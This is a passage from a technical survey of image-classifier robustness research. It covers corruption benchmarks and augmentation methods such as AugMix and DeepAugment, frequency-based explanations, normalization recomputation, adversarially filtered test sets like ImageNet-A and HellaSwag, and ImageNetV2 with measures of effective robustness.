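The generator chooses a noise distribution and draws from it independently for every pixel, so it cannot tailor the noise to each picture as an attacker could. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% carries noise from the current generator, and 20% carries noise from earlier ones so that the classifier stays resistant to old patterns. The generator also restarts from scratch three times per pass through the data.

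Learned noise lowered the mCE to 62%. On the 12 non-noise corruptions, it beat plain Gaussian noise by only 0.6 points of accuracy (47.7% against 47.1%), so most of its advantage was on the noise corruptions. A version whose noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, which makes it look like snow, did better on the snow corruption.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, aimed for variety. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one distortion often memorises it and gains nothing on others. Applying many operations in a row gives more variety, but the picture soon becomes unrecognisable. AugMix gets around this by averaging several lightly altered copies:

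1. Build three chains, each of one to three operations picked at random, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels). The strength of each operation is random too.
2. Run the original picture $x$ through each chain and average the three results with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

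$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The procedure runs twice for every training picture. The classifier then produces three lists of class probabilities, $p_0$ for the original and $p_1,p_2$ for the altered copies. The training loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{k=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac13(p_0+p_1+p_2).$$

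KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, so JS measures how much the three predictions disagree. For example, if the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for both the original and the first copy, but 0.3 and 0.7 for the second copy, the average $M$ is 0.7 and 0.3, and JS is about 0.19. If all three predictions agreed, JS would be zero. Training compares only the original picture's prediction with the label, so the altered copies affect training only through the penalty for disagreement.

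An experiment on corrupted CIFAR-10 images compared the full method with versions that left parts out. Standard training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains alone reduced it to 17.0%, and chains with the agreement term reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing without the agreement term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Random chains therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement.

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and clean error from 23.9% to 22.4% in the researchers' own training runs. It also made predictions steadier on ImageNet-P, reducing the mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4%. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, AugMix was more accurate than learned noise on the 12 non-noise corruptions (50.4% against 47.7%) but scored lower overall.

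### DeepAugment

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, produces distortions that nobody designed individually. It uses networks that take in a picture and put out a picture. One of the two they chose enlarges images and the other compresses and restores them. Undisturbed, both return something close to the input. DeepAugment disturbs them in two places:

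- It changes the network's weights, for example by negating some, setting some to zero or transposing them.
- While a picture passes through, it also changes the signals between layers, for example by flipping them, negating a random part or applying an extra activation function.

The objects usually remain recognisable but take on strange colours, smears and patterns. The researchers used each network to make one distorted copy of the training set, then trained the classifier on both copies and the clean pictures.

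Training on images altered by both networks lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 60.4%, and adding AugMix lowered it further to 53.6%. The enlarging network alone gave 64.0% and the compressing one 67.0%. A variant with random, untrained networks worked about as well on ImageNet-R, so what the two networks had learned seems to matter little.

The other two remedies achieved less with comparable resources. The deeper ResNet-152 had an error score of 69.3%, and pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K gave 65.8%. With a larger ResNeXt-101, the two augmentations together did better on this benchmark than pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures, scoring 44.5% against 51.7%.

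The table gives the Corruption Error of ResNet-50 on five of the 15 corruptions. The two noise rows come from Rusak and colleagues, and the others from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast | JPEG | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80 | 78 | 66 | 71 | 77 | 76.7 |
| Stylized and ordinary pictures | 25.4 | 66 | 69 | 65 | 66 | 70 | 69.3 |
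| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 46 | 72 | 69 | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Learned noise | 24.0 | 39 | 72 | 68 | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 67 | 59 | 65 | 57 | 66 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 49 | 65 | 58 | 61 | 67 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 48 | 61 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 91 | 92 | 118 | 111 | 81 | 94.0 |

### Why noise training can make fog worse

Training on noisy images cut the error on Gaussian noise almost in half, but it did not reduce the error on contrast changes and slightly raised the error on fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this pattern by treating each picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges.

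Most of the power in a natural photograph lies in the low frequencies, and it falls roughly with the square of the frequency. Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies. At ten times the frequency, the photograph's signal is about a hundred times weaker, but the noise is just as strong. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on the low frequencies.

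Noise obscures fine detail, so a network trained on noisy pictures comes to rely more on low frequencies. This protects it against noise and helps against many kinds of blur, which remove fine detail. But it also makes the network more dependent on the frequencies that fog and contrast changes disturb.

The frequencies that a network is sensitive to can be measured directly. The researcher adds a single wave $U_{i,j}$ of fixed strength $r$ to every test picture,

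$$x'=x+r\,U_{i,j},$$

records the error rate, and repeats this for every frequency. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues did so for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their standard network coped well with low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80% for high-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues found that noise training greatly reduces the errors at high frequencies and increases those at low frequencies.

Adversarial training shows the same pattern in an extreme form. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was more accurate than the ordinary network on pixelated pictures (53.4% versus 44.8%), but much less accurate in fog (5.8% versus 45.8%) and under contrast changes (7.8% versus 39.1%). The effect may depend on the architecture. In *Robust ART*, a comparison of 49 hand-designed architectures, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training made transformers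 more robust to every type of noise they tested, including natural corruptions.

Yin and colleagues tried to improve performance on fog by disturbing the low frequencies during training, but performance got worse. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to such disturbances destroying the normal statistics of a photograph. The Fourier account is therefore more useful for explaining the side effects of noise training than for designing new augmentations.

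Some augmentations avoid this trade-off. AugMix made the CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to middle and high frequencies without making it more sensitive to low ones. On ImageNet-C, AugMix improved performance on the contrast corruption by 14 points, and DeepAugment improved performance on fog by 8.

### The similarity objection

The most serious objection to these results is that the augmentations resemble the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues raised it early on, noting that AugMix's posterize operation produces images much like heavily compressed JPEGs. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured the resemblance in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*.

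They describe each image operation $t$ by the average change it causes in a network's internal features $\varphi$:

$$F(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(t(x))-\varphi(x)\big].$$

Two operations that look alike move the features in similar directions, so their values of $F$ lie close together. To compare an augmentation method with a corruption, they drew many operations from the method and measured the distance from the corruption to the nearest one. They used the nearest instead of the average because a method that only occasionally produces something like fog may still prepare a network for fog. They found a strong correlation between this distance and performance, with error on a corruption tending to be lower when the distance was smaller.

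They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. From a large pool of new corruptions, they selected ten, including sparkles, checkerboard patterns and overlaid waves, that lie far from those of ImageNet-C in feature space but are about equally hard for an ordinary network. Recent augmentation methods did markedly less well on the new benchmark, though their benefits should have been about the same on both if they made networks robust in general. This suggests that much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from training with augmentations that resemble its corruptions.

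To avoid overlap with the test corruptions, AugMix leaves out contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes and uses no noise or blur. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe the operations of AugMix and DeepAugment as disjoint from the test corruptions. These methods therefore do not expose a network to ImageNet-C's fog or motion blur during training.

This answers a charge of cheating, but it doesn't settle the objection, because two different programs can produce similar pictures. AugMix's published code drops the contrast operation but keeps "autocontrast" and "equalize", which also change the range of tones. Motion blur is in effect an average of shifted copies of a picture, and AugMix also averages shifted copies. Contrast and motion blur are among the corruptions on which AugMix gained most. But some similarity is probably unavoidable, because no training method prepares a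 network for changes that have nothing in common with its training. The objection mainly limits how far one can generalise from a good mCE.

Later figures vary more than the 2021 result. Yang and colleagues report results on both benchmarks for ResNet-50 networks trained in several ways. The table shows how far mCE fell relative to their ordinary network.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
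|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Mixup | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Suppress and Diversify | 4.3 | 1.2 |

TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each picture. Its operations include contrast and brightness changes, so Mintun and colleagues would predict its smaller gain on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels, does not closely resemble any corruption in either benchmark, and it gained more on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix gained about equally on both, but this version is a weak test of the full method because its mCE was 72.8%, well above the 65.3% of the network its developers released.

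The last row is Yang and colleagues' own method. It scores a network's filters by how little their output changes when an image is corrupted, keeps the most stable filters and replaces the rest with flipped or shuffled copies of the stable ones. Most of its benefit disappears on the dissimilar corruptions. When they applied it to the AugMix network, the mCE improved by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but worsened by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. The similarity problem therefore also affects methods that are not augmentations.

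### Images made by a diffusion model

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, tested the same augmentations on a much more distant kind of change. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to show familiar objects against odd backgrounds, such as a bench in a swimming pool, or with odd textures and materials. They kept only pictures that all four chosen models misclassified, then had people check that the object was recognisable, which left 4,835 pictures.

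| ResNet-50 training | mCE on ImageNet-C (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| Learned noise | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | 70.31 | 9.37 |

DeepAugment lowered mean corruption error by 11.43 points but also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-D by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like ImageNet-C do not accurately represent real robustness in their setting.

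The result is good evidence that the augmentations did not help here. It is weak evidence that they did harm, because a difference of 0.85 points amounts to about 41 pictures, which chance could produce. All five networks also score near the bottom of the scale, because one of the four models used to select the pictures was a ResNet-50. If anything, that selection should have favoured the augmented networks, whose errors differ more from an ordinary ResNet-50's, but they still gained nothing.

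These augmentations unsurprisingly did not help on ImageNet-D, since more than three quarters of its pictures test unusual backgrounds and none of the augmentations puts an object into a new scene. Training on similar pictures did help. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small ResNet-18 on generated images that the selection models had classified correctly, its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most on changes that resemble it. Results on natural shifts are similarly mixed, with large gains on ImageNet-R's renditions and hardly any on ImageNet-A.

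### Recomputing the normalization statistics

One further experiment, which involves no new training, changed the picture of why corruption hurts in the first place. ResNets contain batch normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a standard scale. For each channel (the output of one learned filter), such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

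$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch. At test time it uses averages stored from the training images, and these averages can be badly wrong for corrupted images.

In an invented example, a channel has a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, so a strong response of 4 is normalized to $(4-2)/1=2$. If fog lowers the channel's mean to 0.5 and its standard deviation to 0.5, an equally strong response, two standard deviations above the mean, is 1.5. Normalizing it with the stored values gives $(1.5-2)/1=-0.5$, which the next step in a ResNet typically sets to zero. Normalizing it with the mean and standard deviation of the foggy images gives $(1.5-0.5)/0.5=2$ again.

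Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed these statistics on the corrupted test images, without using labels or changing the learned weights. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, about as much as with the best noise training. The mCE of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix fell from 53.6% to 45.4%.

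These figures imply that wrong statistics account for roughly a third of the accuracy that an ordinary ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-C. The same weights recover that share once the signals are back on the right scale, so it does not come from a lack of useful features or from a destroyed image. Texture bias cannot explain it either, unless recomputing the statistics somehow changes which cues the network uses. The augmented network gained less from recomputation (8.2 points against 14.5), which suggests that augmentation had already corrected part of the same problem. The gains from augmentation and recomputation are still largely additive, so augmentation must also do something else.

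The procedure works best on a batch of images that all have the same kind of corruption, which a camera moving from fog into sunlight does not provide. It also uses information about the test that ImageNet-C's original protocol withholds from the network, so scores with and without adaptation are not directly comparable. Standard vision transformers have no stored statistics of this kind, so the procedure cannot be applied to them.

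Yang and colleagues add some evidence about where the damage occurs. In a ResNet-18, they measured how much each internal feature changes under corruption, relative to the change in the picture. The share of stable features was high in the first layers and fell steadily with depth, under both noise and fog. They then switched off half of the filters in the first stage and retrained only a final classification layer on clean pictures. Networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption than those that kept the other half.

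An ordinary network thus contains some filters that withstand corruption, which fits the finding that correct statistics alone restore part of its accuracy. However, the experiment measures points of accuracy lost, so it can make less accurate networks look more robust, as relative mCE does.

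## ImageNet-A and photographs chosen because a model failed, 2019 to 2021

ImageNet-A contains only unaltered photographs, so the objection that augmentations merely resemble the test corruptions does not apply to it. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of familiar ImageNet classes and kept only some of those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They searched existing pictures for failures instead of changing pictures until the classifier failed, as an attacker would. Basart, a co-author, also uses the plainer term "hard-negative examples".

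### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that any confusion among them would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out classes that overlap (such as "bee" and "honeycomb"), classes that often form the background ("valley") and classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 ("iPod"). They then downloaded photographs that users had labelled or tagged, mainly from Flickr and from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations.

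For dragonflies, the selection went as follows:

1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist.
2. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph. A photograph dropped out if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. Some confusions were far more common than others, so a program kept at most 15 examples of each. This left 1,452.
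4. Graduate students chose 80 by hand, checking that each was clear and showed only one of the classes. They could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

About one dragonfly photograph in a thousand made it into the test. The students had memorised the class list for this work, which took several months and produced 7,500 photographs in all. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. (The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which tests whether a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar objects.)

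### Typical errors

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring errors. Training links the whole picture to the label, so things that often appear near an object can become cues for it. Networks predict "hummingbird" for pictures containing a feeder, "shovel" for those with snow and "garbage truck" for those with a dumpster. They also overgeneralise shapes, predicting "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" for keyboards and calculators. Some predictions are erratic. Classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

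These are impressions from browsing, not counts. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) provide a rough count of the background errors. They drew 100 of the photographs at random, ran a ResNeXt-50 on them and used a standard tool to highlight the regions that most influenced each prediction. The network got six right. In about 70% of its errors, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. It labelled one stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, largely because of the surroundings.

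### Augmentation, pretraining and architecture

The networks used to filter the images score about zero on ImageNet-A by construction. For a fairer baseline, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, which reached 2.17% accuracy. Random guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. The paper's 2021 version also covers vision transformers.

| Remedy | Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
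|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50 | 2.17 |
| Augmentation | Adversarial training | 1.68 |
| | Style transfer | 2.30 |
| | AugMix | 3.8 |
| | Cutout | 4.4 |
| | Mixup | 6.6 |
| | CutMix | 7.3 |
| Pretraining | Places365 (scenes) | 1.56 |
| | ImageNet-21K | 11.41 |
| Size and architecture | ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| | ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.17 |
| | Res2Net-50 | 14.59 |
| | Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
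| | DeiT-small | 19.1 |
| | DeiT-base | 28.2 |

The augmentations that did best on ImageNet-C helped little on ImageNet-A. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the combination that had lowered the mCE to 53.6%. It scored 3.87% on ImageNet-A, about the same as AugMix alone. The most helpful method was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion.

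Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's score, but a variant called AdvProp, which trains on both clean and adversarially altered images, helped a stronger network. In Li and colleagues' comparison, AdvProp raised the score of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, from 38.09% to 44.70%.

Only one of three sources of extra data clearly helped. Pretraining on Places365, a large collection of scenes, lowered accuracy slightly. Fine-tuning the baseline on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 pictures per class, brought no clear improvement on the remaining 20%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many pictures as ImageNet, raised accuracy more than fivefold to 11.41%, from about 160 correct pictures to about 860. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a gain of less than 10% from ten times the data, which is correct only in percentage points.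 By comparison, CutMix more than tripled accuracy.

They concluded that better architectures were more promising than more data. The results for Res2Net, a version of ResNet whose blocks process features at several scales, support this. Size alone helped less, as tripling the depth of ResNet-50 improved accuracy less than half as much as pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Larger models still did better within each family. The accuracy of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, rose from 7.25% in its smallest version to 28.2% in its largest.

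DeiT's lead over Res2Net may come from its training rather than its architecture. DeiT-small has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50 and scored 4.5 points higher, but its training included Mixup, which had raised ResNet-50's score by 4.4 points. If Mixup helped DeiT-small as much as ResNet-50, it accounts for nearly the whole difference.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues drew the same overall conclusion about ImageNet-A. Larger models, self-attention and pretraining help, while diverse augmentation usually doesn't help much. (They count Squeeze-and-Excitation, which rescales a network's channels according to the whole picture, as a form of self-attention.)

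### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the relationship between ImageNet-A scores and ordinary accuracy. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance. Above that point, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On other natural shifts, one smooth trend fits nearly all standard models, and ImageNet-A should show a similar trend if it measured robustness in general.

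The similarity of image classifiers helps explain this. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, assume that two models agree more often than expected from their accuracies alone, and show that this produces a straight-line trend unless the shift is large. When images are filtered against one model, the same similarity makes the trend bend.

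Suppose the filter model is right on a share $q$ of the candidate photographs, so that a share $1-q$ survives. Another model is right on a share $a$ of the candidates, including a share $s$ on which the filter model is right too. Its accuracy on the surviving photographs is

$$\frac{a-s}{1-q}.$$

Take the extreme case in which a stronger model is right wherever a weaker one is:

- For a model weaker than the filter model, $s=a$, so its accuracy is 0 however good it is.
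- For a stronger model, $s=q$, so its accuracy is $(a-q)/(1-q)$, which rises by $1/(1-q)$ points for every point of $a$.

The filter removed 89% of the dragonflies, so $q=0.89$, and each extra percentage point of accuracy on the unfiltered photographs adds about nine points on those that remain. Out of 1,000 such photographs, the filter leaves 110. A model that is right on 910 of the 1,000, 20 more than the filter model, gets 20 of the 110 right, or 18%. The factor of nine is close to the slope that Taori and colleagues measured, though partly by luck, since this calculation ignores the later selection steps.

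ImageNet-A therefore can't rank models below the bend. AlexNet scores 1.77% and ResNet-18 1.15%, although AlexNet makes far more errors on ordinary pictures. Above the bend, a large gain on ImageNet-A may reflect a small gain in ordinary accuracy. If each point of ordinary accuracy adds eight points on ImageNet-A, Res2Net-50's 12.4-point lead over ResNet-50 requires at most 1.6 points more accuracy on ordinary pictures of these classes. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce harder distribution shifts.

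### Swag and BERT

Language researchers had already seen models quickly learn to do well on a filtered test. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, and the right answer is that she sets her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. Simple classifiers learned to tell real endings from generated ones by their style, and a filter repeatedly replaced the wrong endings they caught with ones that fooled them. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the best model answered 59% correctly.

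Two months later, the pretrained language model BERT reached 86%. Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that filtering can create tests that are hard only for the models that existed at the time.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had succeeded on Swag. BERT still chose the right ending 74.8% of the time without the start of the story, and 60.4% of the time when the words of each ending were also shuffled. It had largely learned to recognise the style of the program that wrote the wrong endings. They built a new test, HellaSwag, using a better program to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. People scored 95.6% and the largest BERT 47.3%, while the model that had reached 59% on Swag fell to 33.3%. As with ImageNet-A, filtering against a strong model made the test hard for weaker ones too.

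One clear advantage of ImageNet-A over Swag is that a later classifier can't succeed by detecting a generator's style, because no program made any part of the photographs.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied filtering more systematically, using 18 filter models and four sets of language questions. Stronger filters generally lowered scores, but the ranking of the models changed with the filter, and nearly every model dropped several places when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. Stronger filters also selected more examples on which human annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a test's difficulty by the filter model's score. By this reasoning, ResNet-50's near-zero score is a poor measure of how hard ImageNet-A is, and even the retrained ResNet-50 may be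 an unusually low baseline.

Doubtful labels are a smaller problem in ImageNet-A, since people chose the final photographs. Li and colleagues had volunteers check all 7,500, and they discarded only 127. Some of these showed objects of several classes. In the others they could not find the labelled object, and one picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance.

### Small objects and cluttered backgrounds

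Li and colleagues suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are an important reason the photographs are hard. Their volunteers cut out the labelled object in each of the remaining 7,373 photographs, and every network they tested improved.

| Network | Whole photograph (%) | Cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
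| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object. When Li and colleagues kept the objects at roughly their original size, ResNet-50 reached 16.94%, so about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background. The ResNet-50 figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the images were selected so that its accuracy started at zero and could only rise when the pictures changed. The other networks were not subject to this selection effect, and they still gained between 11 and 29 points.

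Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% without anyone marking the object, by enlarging each photograph and keeping only the centre. They also tried many zoom levels at nine positions in each picture, and counted a position as successful if any zoom level there gave the right answer. On ImageNet-A, the success rate at the centre was about 25 points higher than at the worst position, compared with one to five points on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of the size and position of objects in ImageNet, attributes such biases to photographers' habit of placing the subject in the middle. Taesiri and colleagues warn that progress on ImageNet-A may partly reflect networks learning to zoom in on the centre, although the test was meant to measure how well they recognise objects in unusual forms.

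Poor framing doesn't explain all the errors. Li and colleagues also assembled 3,286 photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong even after cropping, and trimmed them so that the object filled about as much of the picture as in ImageNet. The best network classified 49.57% of these correctly. Two people who had practised on ImageNet pictures scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the objects, which may be partly hidden, damaged or seen from an odd angle. But each person also missed more than a fifth of the sample, so some of these photographs are hard for people too.

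### Errors that transfer between architectures

The most durable finding is that very different networks fail on the same photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to doubt this would happen, because in earlier language research BERT's errors had not transferred reliably even to a weaker model. On ImageNet-A, VGG-19's accuracy was 2.11% and DenseNet-121's was 2.16%, although neither was used to select the photographs.

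The bend makes such scores unsurprising for networks no stronger than the filter model. The results for stronger networks are more informative. DeiT-base, which uses no convolution, misclassified 72% of photographs chosen because they fooled ResNet-50, a convolutional network. This suggests that the two networks' errors are related, since otherwise filtering against ResNet-50 would hardly have lowered DeiT-base's accuracy.

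The models' shared weakness may come more from their shared training set than from any architecture. ImageNet's pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, which prepare a model poorly for small objects in cluttered scenes. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) introduced a method in which one network labels unlabelled pictures and a second network learns from them under added noise. With about 300 million pictures from outside ImageNet and a very large EfficientNet, the method reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A. This result fits this explanation, but the method increased model size and data together, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

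## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy, 2019 to 2021

Low scores on ImageNet-A are hard to interpret because Hendrycks and colleagues chose its photographs for their difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid selecting for difficulty by repeating the collection of ImageNet's test images as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but a model's accuracy on the original images almost completely predicted its accuracy on the new ones. Other researchers soon used this relationship as a baseline for judging whether a model was robust or merely accurate.

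### A second ImageNet test set

For almost a decade, researchers had tuned their models on the same 50,000 validation images, so some of the apparent progress might have been specific to those images. Testing the models on new images of the same kind would show whether it was.

Recht and colleagues gathered candidate pictures from Flickr, using queries and upload dates similar to those used for ImageNet. Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the candidates in the same way as for the original dataset. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it as showing its class. The workers also judged some of the original validation pictures, which gave selection frequencies for those too. For each class, the researchers then drew ten new pictures with the same mix of frequencies as the original ones. If 30% of the original goldfish pictures had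 a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, three of the ten new ones came from that range. These 10,000 pictures make up ImageNetV2.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30, 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
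| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

A straight line summarises the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%.$$

Chance cannot explain the drop, since random error on 10,000 pictures is about one point. Tuning on the old test set is an unlikely cause too. It should have benefited later models most, and their advantage should then have shrunk on new pictures. Instead, each point gained on the old pictures brought 1.11 points on the new ones. (A loss from tuning that is the same for all models would not show up in this way, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.)

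The ImageNetV2 team concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder than the originals, and made two easier test sets from the same candidates to see how much difficulty could affect accuracy. ImageNetV2 has an average selection frequency of 0.73. On the set with an average of 0.85, accuracy was only 3.2 points below that on the original test set, and on the set with an average of 0.93 it was 2.1 points above. All three new sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers recognised, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them. That is about the gap between the best convolutional network in the study and the worst one after AlexNet.

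### Noise in the selection of images

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies. A frequency based on ten workers is a rough estimate. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one selection, while the Flickr candidates had not and were worse on average. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers select is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be mediocre and to have scored well by luck.

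Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

To measure the bias, they had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, compared with 71% and 73% in the earlier measurements. They then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true frequencies matched the original ones. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. These measurements are still noisy, and modeling the remaining noise statistically reduced the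 drop to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5.

About 70% of the drop thus came from the selection of harder pictures. The corrected slope is 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, compared with the study's own estimate of 1.13 for the uncorrected data, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less accuracy. ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and the drop on it is weak evidence of how classifiers handle unfamiliar scenes. But the corrected accuracies still lie on a straight line, which matters more for comparing models than the size of the drop.

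### Effective and relative robustness

To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues compare each model's accuracy on shifted images with what the line predicts from its standard accuracy. They motivate this measure with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on standard images to 75% on shifted ones, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model gets more shifted images right, but it loses 14 points while the first loses five.

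The prediction comes from 78 standard models, which trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and without any special robustness method. The researchers plot each model's standard accuracy against its accuracy under the shift and fit a line. They first convert both accuracies to the logit scale,

$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which stretches the ends of the range, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. A line on ordinary axes eventually gives impossible answers. The formula for ImageNetV2 above, for instance, predicts negative accuracy for any model below about 18%.

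Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the fitted line predicts for standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual shifted accuracy and this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Relative robustness (which has nothing to do with relative mCE) compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ from which an intervention produced it:

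$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f).$$

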